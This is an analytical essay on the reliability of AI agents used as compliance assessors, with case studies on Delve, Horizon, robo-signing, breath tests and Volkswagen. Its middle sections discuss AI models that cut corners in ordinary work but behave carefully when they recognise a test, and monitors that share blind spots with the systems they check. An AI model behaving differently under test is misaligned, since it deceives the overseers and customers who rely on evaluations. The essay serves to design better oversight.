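If an AI model writes a company's compliance documents and a similar model assesses them, the assessor may favour them because they resemble its own writing. In an early test of this kind of bias, reported in *AIs Favoring AIs*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between products, or between academic papers, based on descriptions written by either a person or a language model. The models consistently tended to choose the items with machine-written descriptions.

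Self-preference bias is harder to measure when a model's own output might really be the best. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the bias from real differences in quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers. The researchers then paired answers with nearly equal scores and asked each of the 20 models to choose the better one. They showed every pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted a choice only if the model picked the same answer both times.

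The bias is the difference between two rates:

bias = (rate of choosing its own answer) − (rate of choosing a designated answer when both come from other models)

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs. The comparison rate was 43.4%, so its bias was about 31 percentage points in its own favour. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 19.3% and 42.2%, a bias of 23 points against itself. Seventeen of the 20 models had a statistically significant bias, eight towards their own answers and nine towards other models' answers.

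More capable models weren't reliably less biased. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) rightly emphasises this result, but it also says that language models tend to overrate their own output, which doesn't fit the nine models that underrated theirs. An auditor therefore has to measure the particular model's bias, rather than assume that it will be lenient towards its own work or apply a standard deduction.

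This measurement would also have to use compliance documents. Yang and colleagues used everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead, and relied on AI models to judge which answers were equal in quality. When three human experts grouped the answers by quality, they agreed with the automated method on 79.8% of pairs. That is reasonable support for the method, because the team deliberately chose hard cases, but some of the "equal" pairs probably weren't equal.

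Making the judge compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. If LongCat's bias fell by that much, it would still favour itself by 21 points.

The best remedy depends on what causes the preference. According to Tech Times, a model partly rewards text that it finds statistically probable, as its own writing naturally is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) raises another possibility, that a model treats a certain style as good and both writes in it and rewards it. In either case, disguising the author's style might help. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025) found that altering text to hide who wrote it could make AI judges more accurate, though some alterations didn't help. For compliance work, someone would have to check that the rewriting hadn't changed the facts. For example, changing "staff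 must review access quarterly" to "staff review access quarterly" barely affects the style but turns a requirement into a description of what happened.

### Wording, order and repeated runs

If small changes to a document can make a judge more accurate, they can presumably make it less accurate too. A company could exploit this by rewording its access policy until the agent passes it. Even an honest company might get a different result after an editor tidied up the policy without changing its meaning.

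The order in which material is presented can matter even more. In Yang and colleagues' data, Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, consistently picked the designated answer in only 0.7% of pairs from other models. This suggests that swapping the order of two answers nearly always changed its choice. The answers were close to equal in quality, so some switching is acceptable, but many access decisions also involve options that are nearly equal.

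Training a model's personality may also affect its judgments. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models trained to have different characters gave the same stories different scores. The study used stories rather than access policies, but the result is a reason to retest a compliance agent after its vendor changes the agent's tone, even if the vendor hasn't changed any rules.

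An agent can also give different answers to exactly the same input, as Copilot did when a New York judge repeated one prompt. Running the agent several times and taking the majority answer helps, but only with errors that vary from run to run. Suppose access controls failed in 1,000 cases, and the agent behaves as follows:

- It wrongly passes 60 cases on every run because it misreads the policy.
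- It wrongly passes another 200 about one time in five, at random.
- It correctly fails the other 740 every time.

A single run produces about 60 + 40 = 100 wrong passes. With a majority vote of five runs, the agent wrongly passes only about 12 of the 200 unpredictable cases, which lowers the total to about 72. Requiring all five runs to pass lowers it to about 60, but more compliant cases will probably fail too. More runs can't remove the last 60, because the agent wrongly passes those cases every time. Consistency is easy to measure because it doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a vendor may be tempted to advertise it as if it were accuracy.

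### Two assessors built on one model

Suppose the database company's agent and its auditor's agent each wrongly pass 10% of failed controls. If their errors are independent, both will pass the same 1% of failed controls. But if both agents use the same underlying model, they may misread the same sentence in the same way. If the auditor's agent repeats 80% of the company agent's wrong passes, both will pass the same 8%. A customer with two signed reports might then expect 10 undetected failures per 1,000 failed controls when there are actually 80.

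If two assessors each have a false-positive rate of *p* and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the probability that both are wrong is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10%, a modest correlation of 0.2 raises the joint error rate from 1% to 2.8%.

Buying the two agents from different vendors doesn't guarantee independence, because both vendors may build on the same model. Even different models can be related, because developers often train new models on text that other models wrote. An AI judge may then favour text from a model related to it. Tech Times calls this "preference leakage" and says it can arise when the judge and the model that wrote the training text are the same, when one descends from the other, or when both belong to the same family. Preference leakage is hard to detect from outside because most developers don't disclose their training sources. *Extreme Self-Preference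 in Language Models* also notes that models' bias towards judgments from their own family persists after researchers account for quality.

The effect was small in Garg's experiment, where judges only slightly favoured stories from their own model family. But Garg also points out that a monitor built on the same model as the system it monitors may share that system's values and blind spots. This is the bigger danger in compliance, because two impartial agents can both fail to look for a second copy of the database.

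A tester can easily measure the joint error rate by giving both agents the same failed controls and evidence, then counting how many controls both agents pass. If the test uses 299 controls and the agents never both pass the same one, the joint rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. Without such a test, a regulator should treat two assessments from the same model as little better than one, and should assume that a human reviewer who reads the agent's answer before approving it adds similarly little. The reviewer should decide at least a sample of cases before seeing the agent's conclusions.

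### Auditing agents and models that recognise a test

Some AI agents audit other AI models rather than documents. An auditing agent questions a model in many ways, gives it tasks, and looks for hidden flaws, such as a tendency to conceal mistakes. Researchers can test the agent by training a flaw into a model and seeing whether the agent finds it, just as they could test a document auditor by planting faults in a company's invoices.

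Suppose an auditing agent finds the planted flaw in 40% of its investigations. If each investigation has an independent 40% chance of success, five investigations will find the flaw at least once 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92). But the same 40% could mean that the agent always finds certain kinds of flaw and never finds the rest, in which case repeating the investigation would not help. A useful report therefore gives the detection rate for each kind of flaw, both for one investigation and for several. It also gives the false-alarm rate on models without a planted flaw, because an agent that flagged every model would have a detection rate of 100%.

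As with invoices, testers can plant only the flaws they think of, and the most serious flaw in a real model may be one nobody has imagined.

Passing a test is weaker evidence if the model detects that it is being tested. Recent models often identify a scenario as a possible test, because test scenarios can look artificial. A model that cuts corners in ordinary work might then behave carefully during the test.

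Suppose a regulator thinks a compliance agent is equally likely to be sound or to cut corners. A sound agent always passes the test. An agent that cuts corners also always passes if it suspects it is being tested, but otherwise passes only 20% of the time.

- If neither kind of agent ever suspects a test, a pass raises the probability that the agent is sound from 50% to 83%.
- If the agent that cuts corners suspects a test 90% of the time, it passes 92% of the time overall, and a pass raises the probability only to 52%.

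Mixing unmarked test cases into ordinary work is better than asking more questions of the same kind, which won't help much if the agent recognises them all. For example, an engineer could give a dummy account access to the real customer database without approval and see whether that night's check catches it. An agent may recognise a test without showing it, so its accuracy on real cases that people check afterwards is better evidence than its behaviour in a demonstration.

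When an AI agent assesses another AI system, either or both might behave differently during a test than in normal use.

### Proving that a test took place

A customer who hears that the agent scored 98% in a test may wonder whether the vendor made up the number, or tested a better model than the one it sells. Cryptographic attestation can partly resolve these doubts without requiring the vendor to publish its model.

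*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using secure hardware, called a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner normally can't read or change. In outline, it works like this:

1. The vendor loads its model into the protected area, and the auditor loads the test.
2. The hardware records hash values that identify the model, the test and the program that runs them.
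3. The program runs the test and calculates the score.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the hash values and the score, using a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
5. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash values with those of the model and test named in the vendor's claim.

The method can keep both the model and the test questions secret. Its main drawback, as *Attestable Audits* acknowledges, is that it requires trusting the hardware's makers. If an attacker breaks the processor's protection, the processor's signature may no longer prove anything. The vendor also has to run the test on suitable hardware, but the model can still run more or less normally.

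The alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, use a compact form of such proofs:

1. The vendor publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. This prevents the vendor from swapping in different weights later without detection.
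2. The vendor runs the model on a public set of test inputs.
3. Software produces a proof that those weights gave those outputs.
4. The vendor packages the proofs with the resulting score, and anyone can check them without seeing the weights.

This method doesn't require trust in a processor, but the software has to prove every step of the model's calculation, which takes far more computing power than running the model once. South and colleagues demonstrated the method on a range of real models, and the computing power required varied by model. For the very large models behind today's AI agents, proving every nightly check would probably take too much computing power, though a vendor might prove one periodic test of a smaller model.

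Either method can prove that a named model got a stated score on a named test, but not that the test measures compliance. A valid proof could show that o3 mini achieved an agreement score of 0.624 on AIReg-Bench, and the model would still be too lenient on more than half of the excerpts. If the experts had marked an answer wrongly, the mistake would affect the proven score.

A vendor can also mislead people with a valid proof. It could train the model on the test, which is particularly easy when the inputs are public. It could test 20 versions and publish only the best score. It could test one version and sell another, unless the customer can check which version runs each night. Secret questions, a public register of every attempt and a signed record of the version in use would address these problems, but each needs someone other than the vendor to run or check it.

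Marino and Lane want the information that goes into an automated inspector to be "attestable", because much of it may come from untrusted suppliers. They describe verifying such information remotely as an open problem. For the database company, hardware could prove that the agent read a particular list of approved staff, but not that a manager had approved the people on it.

### Measurements to require before relying on an assessor

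The draft reliability factors for federal courts ask whether anyone has validated a system in circumstances similar to the case. For an AI assessor, a court or regulator could make that question specific by asking for these figures:

- **The false-positive rate for each kind of requirement.** The database company's agent might wrongly pass 0 of 299 encryption failures but 30 of 299 access failures. An average of 5% would hide the difference.
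- **Agreement among the experts who set the right answers**, measured before they discuss the cases or see the agent's conclusions.
- **The share of checks that the agent didn't complete**, and how often it reported this correctly.
- **The change in results** after rewording the documents, reordering them or running the agent again.
- **The joint error rate** with any other AI assessor whose report is supposed to provide a second opinion.
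- **The error rate on unannounced cases** in ordinary work, alongside the rate on the formal test.

All of these figures should describe the version that did the work, with the same instructions and tools. Cryptographic attestation could help prove this. A regulator could also keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly.

If two careful experts read the same access policy and disagree about 20% of contractors, the requirement may not be ready for automation. The company should first rewrite the policy, for example to state whether a contractor keeps access while a renewal is pending.

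## Cases in which certificates or trusted systems proved false

A customer can learn little from an assessor's error rate if the assessor skips the work, or if the product being assessed behaves well only during the test. Both have happened, mostly with technology much simpler than an AI agent. The most recent case involves a company that sold AI-assisted compliance, and the facts are still disputed.

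### Delve and SOC 2 reports

If the database company wants to sell to a bank, the bank will probably ask for a SOC 2 report, an accountant's opinion on the company's security controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year.

Management describes the system, lists the controls and signs its assertion, but accountants must run the tests, report the results and write the opinion themselves.

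Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sold software for getting through this process in days instead of months and said AI agents did much of the work. Around December 2025, someone anonymously emailed several hundred of its customers to say that their reports had leaked through a public spreadsheet and were fraudulent. One of those customers, also anonymous, compared notes with others and made the detailed accusations in *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026).

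The central accusation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence. According to deepdelver, some leaked drafts already contained the opinion, the tests and the results, while the spaces for the customer's description and signature were blank. In one test entry, someone typed "g" as the company's name and website, and the resulting draft still included an independent auditor's report.

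The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and deepdelver found the same sentence about endpoint security in 493 of them. All 259 Type II reports had identical tests and conclusions. Each stated that certain controls could not be tested because the company had had no security incidents, no significant changes in key roles and no departing customers.

Inc. reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. That is a reasonable explanation for the sentence about endpoint security, since many small companies run similar tools, but not for the conclusions, which are about events at particular companies. If each of the 259 companies had even a 5% chance of losing a customer during its review period, and these chances were independent, the probability that none did would be about one in 590,000. The reports also listed cybersecurity insurance as a control, but the conclusion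 beside it was about cyber incidents. An auditor who read that page should have noticed that the conclusion didn't establish whether the company was insured.

A better defence, which Delve reportedly gave one customer, is that the drafts were only a starting point and the auditors did their own work before signing. In reply, deepdelver compared the drafts for two companies, Ziina and Cluely, with their final reports and found that the only change to the text was the audit firm's digital signature. Two comparisons are a small sample, although deepdelver maintains that the same is true of the other companies' reports.

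The account also reflects badly on Delve's customers. The platform allegedly let them accept, with a click, ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened. deepdelver admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it didn't have time to rewrite them. This admission makes the account more believable in one way, but the company's conduct also gives deepdelver a motive to blame Delve.

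In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, denies the accusations and blames an attacker who, he says, bought the product under false pretences, stole internal data and used it for a smear campaign. He says the posts mix fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context, and omit more than 600 automated tests. He also concedes that Delve grew quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company offered free re-audits, dropped some audit firms and halted "any automation that interacts with audit workflows".

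Even if the documents were stolen, that wouldn't make them false. Kaushik himself describes the leaked file as "our audit tracking spreadsheet", so the dispute seems to be mostly about what the documents mean. His statement doesn't explain why the conclusions were identical.

Inc. names Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among the customers that left Delve for rivals, while Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable said it was not a Delve customer. Both could be true if Lovable had already left. The startup accelerator Y Combinator, an early backer, also cut ties with Delve, according to UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. At least one public company had reportedly advertised a Delve-based report in its SEC filings, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that companies relying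 on flawed certifications might bear the liability themselves.

The AICPA, the accounting profession's membership body, says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, though it does not name Delve. It promises to act against members who did not follow professional standards or were not enrolled in peer review, in which accounting firms inspect one another's work. It can also refer unlicensed firms to state regulators, but it has no similar power to discipline a software company.

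In May 2026, the AICPA also told peer reviewers to look for copied work. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, explains that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable, reviewers may pull about five engagements and compare them. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the firm didn't tailor its work, and untailored engagements don't meet professional standards. The check is sensible because a bank that receives one report can't tell that 258 others have the same conclusions, while a reviewer with five of them would see it within an hour. Separately, the Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has proposed changes to the criteria used in SOC 2 examinations, with comments open until mid-January.

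Delve is also a defendant in a proposed class action in Texas, *White and Beltran v. Mercor*. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, hackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used software library, in March 2026, and the recruiting company Mercor was among the thousands of businesses affected. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications through Delve. The plaintiffs are also suing Mercor and LiteLLM's owner, and they allege that at least 494 reports were fabricated.

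That number matches the count in deepdelver's analysis, so the complaint probably repeats the earlier accusation and shouldn't count as a second source for it. The plaintiffs also treat LiteLLM's decision to leave Delve as an implicit admission that its certifications were inadequate, but any company might leave a vendor accused of fraud, even if it trusted its own report. Causation may be the hardest part of the case, because Mercor wasn't a Delve customer and the hackers got in with stolen publishing credentials, which a thorough audit might not have prevented.

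None of these accounts reports that a court, regulator or professional body has made a finding against Delve or its auditors. Even if every accusation is true, the case provides little evidence about how accurate AI assessors are, because deepdelver alleges that the product contained hardly any AI and relied on a template and a signature.

### The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

Delve's reports claimed that an auditor had tested something. British courts, by contrast, convicted hundreds of people using figures from an accounting system, without requiring prosecutors to prove that the system was working.

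The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built and maintained, in its branches in 1999. The people who ran the branches, called subpostmasters, were mostly self-employed, and the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls. If Horizon showed £30,000 in the branch and the safe contained £20,000, the Post Office would typically demand the £10,000 difference. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. English law allows private prosecutions, so the Post Office could investigate and prosecute cases in which it was also the alleged victim.

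Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 limited this presumption in criminal trials. Anyone offering a computer record had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended dropping this requirement because it thought section 69 was burdensome and did little to catch the errors that mattered. Without it, a defendant could still challenge a record by producing evidence of a fault. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the repeal took effect in April 2000, just as Horizon was spreading through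 the branches.

Evidence of faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, was usually in Fujitsu's error records, which subpostmasters had no way to search. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, argued at her 2010 trial that Horizon was unreliable, and her lawyers asked repeatedly for more data. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

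Section 69 had been a weak safeguard even before its repeal. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords decided that a store detective could prove a shop's till system was working, although she was no computer expert. Long after the law stopped requiring it, Fujitsu's witnesses kept using a standard paragraph, much like the old statutory wording, stating that the system had been operating properly at all material times. If Parliament had kept section 69, the Post Office would probably have filed that paragraph in every case, which would have helped Misra less than the error records.

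About 550 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office and obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". Bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. Fujitsu's staff could also alter those accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied.

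The criminal courts followed in April 2021, when the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly or disclose what it knew about Horizon. Hundreds of other people had not appealed, some because they wanted nothing more to do with courts. Parliament therefore passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without individual appeals. Scotland passed its own act. The government accepted that this would clear some people who had stolen money, because nobody could now reliably tell them apart from the innocent.

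In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers operate correctly for criminal cases. It suggested that any change exclude material that a device merely records, such as breathalyser readouts. The consultation closed that April, and the presumption was still in force at the end of the year.

Horizon's record of processing millions of transactions correctly, which the Post Office's defenders used to cite, was nearly irrelevant to any one prosecution. Prosecutors pick branches with shortfalls, and the system's errors are concentrated in those branches. Suppose 12,000 branches each balance their accounts once a week, for a total of 624,000 balances a year, and a bug creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000. That is about 62 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest staff cause another 62, half of the shortfalls investigators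 see will be false, even though the system gets 99.99% of balances right.

The same thing could happen with the database company's agent. If it reports that an employee opened the database without approval, the employee's lawyer should ask how many such reports have been correct, rather than how accurate the agent has been over thousands of ordinary logins.

The Post Office Horizon cases are the best available evidence of what a presumption of reliability can do when one side holds all the records. They are weaker evidence of how many convictions the presumption caused, because some defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge, and the Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew would have been a serious problem under any rule of evidence.

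### Foreclosure affidavits signed unread

A common answer to worries about machine-generated statements is to have a person sign them. American mortgage companies tried this on a very large scale before 2010.

In roughly half of US states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's house. To win without a trial, it usually files an affidavit in which an employee swears to the amount owed and the lender's right to foreclose, based on personal knowledge or a review of the records. After house prices collapsed, mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments for lenders, needed thousands of these affidavits. Software and clerks filled in templates with figures from the servicers' databases, and employees signed them in batches, a practice newspapers called robo-signing.

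The best-known signer was Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage, who testified that he signed as many as 10,000 documents a month. A month of eight-hour days has about 10,000 working minutes, so at that rate he had at most about one minute for each document. If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking them all would have required about ten people working full time.

Stephan's practice came to light partly through a foreclosure on a house in Maine. Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer volunteering for the owner, Nicolle Bradbury, questioned Stephan under oath in June 2010. Stephan conceded that he signed foreclosure affidavits without reading them through and without a notary present, although the documents stated that he had sworn to them before one. The judge set aside the ruling against Bradbury and found that GMAC had submitted its affidavit in bad faith.

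That autumn, GMAC and several large banks suspended foreclosures while they reviewed their paperwork. In February 2012, the five largest servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement, which also covered other abuses, required the servicers to make sure that affidavits were accurate and that their signers had reviewed the evidence.

The signature added a false statement, "I have checked this", to figures that might or might not have been right, though they were often right on the main point. Federal bank regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 servicers and reported in 2011 that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, although some of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead for other reasons. The regulators relied heavily on the servicers' own files, so they could have missed errors in the underlying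 payment records.

Still, the signature gave Cox somebody to question. If GMAC's software had sent its conclusion straight to the court, he could not have asked Stephan how long he spent on each document. A required signature is therefore worth keeping on a machine-generated attestation, provided the other side can find out what the signatory did. The first question is how many such documents the person signs in a week. A manager at the database company who signs only three, including the July statement, has at least had time to read them.

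### Breath tests in *State v. Cassidy*

New Jersey police measure drivers' breath alcohol with a machine called the Alcotest. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the state's Supreme Court accepted the machine as reliable on certain conditions, including regular, documented calibration. Twice a year, a State Police coordinator calibrated each machine using vapour from heated solutions of known alcohol concentration. The coordinator had to confirm that the solution was at the right temperature of about 34°C, using a separate thermometer traceable to NIST's standards, and then certify that the calibration had followed the procedure.

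Marc Dennis was one of those coordinators. In 2016, prosecutors charged him with skipping the thermometer check and falsely certifying that he had followed the procedure. The accusation came from within the State Police. No driver could have discovered a skipped check, because the certificates looked the same either way. More than 20,000 people had given breath samples on machines he had calibrated.

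The temperature matters because warmer liquid gives off more alcohol, roughly 7% more per degree. If the solution is one degree too cool, the vapour is weaker than labelled, and a technician who adjusts the machine to match the label will make it read about 7% too high. A driver whose true level is 0.075% would then register about 0.080%, the legal limit. Other probes also measured the temperature during calibration, but they came with the manufacturer's equipment, so the separate thermometer was the independent check on them.

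Eileen Cassidy, who had pleaded guilty to drunk driving after a test on one of these machines, asked to withdraw her plea. The Supreme Court appointed a retired judge to hear the scientific evidence. In November 2018 it adopted his conclusion that the state had failed to show that the results were reliable without the thermometer check. The court threw out Cassidy's conviction and held that such results were inadmissible. The other drivers could then challenge their convictions, though the state could still rely on other evidence, such as an officer's observations.

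The state had to prove reliability by clear and convincing evidence, and one required step was missing, so the court ruled against it without finding that Cassidy's reading was wrong or that any particular machine was off by a degree. In England, by contrast, Horizon's records were admitted against a subpostmaster unless she could point to a fault, and the people who knew about the faults worked for the other side.

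Most of the 20,000 readings were probably close to correct, so New Jersey's approach will have benefited some drunk drivers. But the burden fell on the organisation that employed the coordinator and could have checked his work. The ruling also gives organisations a reason to preserve calibration evidence. If the database company's agent has to pass a weekly test on a dummy database, a court following *Cassidy* would want proof that the test took place, and a signed form wouldn't be enough once someone had shown that the signer skipped steps.

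Certificates like Dennis's raise a separate Sixth Amendment question when prosecutors use them without calling the person who signed. His testimony might have exposed the missing step, but only if a defence lawyer had thought to ask about the thermometer.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In the New Jersey case, someone allegedly failed to carry out the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars really did take theirs, and passed.

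Before a company can sell a car model in the United States, the EPA has to certify that the model meets emissions limits. The agency relies largely on the manufacturer's own laboratory tests and repeats some of them. In these tests, the car runs on rollers and follows a published sequence of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected these tests from signs such as the car's speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had run and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. During a detected test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. In ordinary driving it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

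Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected American diesels to be clean and wanted to show European regulators that this was possible. It paid a team at West Virginia University to put portable instruments in three cars and drive them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The same Volkswagens passed when tested in a California laboratory.

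The team published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen spent more than a year offering technical explanations and a recall that didn't fix the problem. It admitted the truth in September 2015, while regulators were refusing to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion fine.

Road tests of three cars revealed what years of official laboratory testing had missed. More laboratory tests wouldn't have helped, since a car programmed to cheat on a test will pass it every time. A small sample was enough because every car of the same model ran the same software. For the same reason, an auditor can learn a lot about a fixed invoice rule from two well-chosen cases. The European Union has since added tests on real roads, where the driver and the traffic vary too much for software to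 recognize a set test pattern.

Volkswagen's engineers had to deliberately write the software that detected emissions tests, but an AI agent might learn, without anyone intending it, to behave differently when tested. An honest vendor could then believe the test results, and an investigator might find no incriminating line of code.

### Failures the cases share

| Case | Who did the checking | What the affected person could examine | What exposed the problem |
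|---|---|---|---|
| Delve (alleged) | Audit firms from Delve's network | One finished report | A leak of hundreds of reports |
| Horizon | The Post Office and Fujitsu | Branch accounts, but few of the error records | A group lawsuit that obtained the error records |
| Robo-signing | Employees of the mortgage servicer | The affidavit and, with a lawyer, its signer | Questioning under oath |
| *Cassidy* | A State Police sergeant | A calibration certificate | A report from inside the police |
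| Volkswagen | Mostly Volkswagen | The car | Road tests by a university |

In each case, the person doing the checking worked for, or was chosen by, someone who wanted a particular answer. Payment alone can't explain these failures, because companies also pay for nearly all honest audits, and Dennis, a salaried policeman, earned nothing extra from a conviction. It is more useful to ask what happens to assessors who report bad news. If Delve's critics are right, an audit firm in its network that refused to pass customers would have lost a stream of easy work. A customer of the database company could ask how often its auditor has issued an unfavourable opinion. deepdelver recalls Delve boasting that it had never failed an audit, which should have deterred a careful buyer.

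The biggest practical difference was whether challengers could question a witness or test the product themselves. Cox questioned one witness for a few hours and found out more about GMAC's affidavits than judges had learned from accepting thousands of them. The West Virginia team needed only some rented cars and instruments, because Volkswagen couldn't stop people from driving its products. Subpostmasters had no comparable way to test Horizon, and the false shortfalls continued for years. A compliance agent is much more like Horizon than like a car, since a customer can't test it unless the contract allows it.

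These five cases can't show how common false certificates are, because they are famous for having gone wrong and undiscovered frauds are missing from any list. They don't show that most SOC 2 reports are copied or that most breath tests are worthless. But it is worrying that only the State Police found their own problem. In the other four cases, the ordinary checks kept producing clean results until an outsider, a leaker or a judge obtained something that the checkers hadn't expected anyone to see.

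The database company could give its customers some of that power with little effort. A customer could choose any week from the past six months and ask for the complete nightly log, the agent's findings and the policy in force that week. The company couldn't prepare because it wouldn't know in advance which week the customer would choose. The customer could also ask to speak to the person who signed the July statement and have them explain one finding from start to finish, which would be difficult for someone who had only clicked "approve".

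## Who is accountable when an AI agent certifies another system

An AI agent can write a compliance attestation, but under present law it can't be the signatory. A customer who wants someone to be accountable for the attestation will need a person or a company to sign it.

Federal law often accepts a written declaration in place of a sworn affidavit. Under section 1746 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, the declaration must come from a "person" who signs it "as true under penalty of perjury". In federal statutes, "person" generally means an individual or an organisation such as a company. The Justice Department's *Perjury Cases* explains that prosecutors can charge a false declaration as perjury even without a sworn oath. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, which a court cannot impose on an AI agent, even if the agent produced the required wording.

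Professional rules lead to the same result, because an AI agent meets none of the conditions they set. The PCAOB's attestation standard covers work by certified public accountants, the AICPA's equivalent requires the accounting firm's signature on the report, and state laws reserve such reports for licensed firms. In the EU, a notified body (an outside assessor that a government has approved to certify products) must have legal personality and normally carry liability insurance.

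Legislators could make software a legal person, as they did for companies. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" that pay for the damage they cause, but the European Commission never proposed such a law. Idaho and Utah have since banned legal personhood for AI. Legal personhood would help an injured customer only if owners also had to give each agent enough money or insurance to pay claims. Otherwise, a vendor could blame every false attestation on an agent with no assets.

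### Whose statement it is

US legislatures settled most of this question a generation ago, for much simpler software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, covers "electronic agents", which are programs that act without human review. Two such programs can form a contract without anyone knowing at the time. An electronic record binds a person if it was that person's act, and under the drafters' commentary, that includes acts of the person's electronic agent. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

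If a company gave its agent a signing key and set it to issue a statement every July, the statement is the company's, even if no employee read it. The commentary bases this on the view that a tool has no will of its own, but it also anticipated that programs might one day act autonomously and left courts to adapt. A company could therefore argue that its agent went beyond anything it had authorised. That argument should fail against a customer who couldn't have known the agent's limits, just as a shop can't disown a sales assistant's promise by revealing a private instruction not to make it.

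In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's web page ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. A tribunal in British Columbia took the airline's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that idea. It found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Other courts don't have to follow this small-claims decision, and Air Canada offered little evidence, but a higher court seems unlikely to accept the airline's argument.

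According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, a Connecticut law in effect since October 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

Deciding what the company knew is much harder, and many penalties depend on it. Suppose the agent recorded in May that access controls had failed, no employee read the entry, and the agent left the failure out of the July statement. The statement is the company's, but it isn't clear that the company knew about the failure. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. That approach works for a program with fixed rules, since the programmer decided in advance what it would do. It is harder to apply to the agent, because nobody decided in advance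 how it would interpret a particular email.

US courts have faced a version of this problem with human employees. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that a contractor's guilty knowledge could not be proved by adding up innocent facts that different employees knew. A company that builds a system to detect failures and arranges for nobody to read the results is better understood as having chosen not to know about them, though it could argue that an unread entry in an agent's log deserves even less weight than what an employee knew.

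### Company officers

The chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company sign two certifications under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 302 requires them to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. The section also makes them responsible for establishing and maintaining internal controls, and they can't avoid that responsibility by buying a control from a vendor.

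Section 906 adds criminal penalties, though not for carelessness. Under the U.S. Code, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

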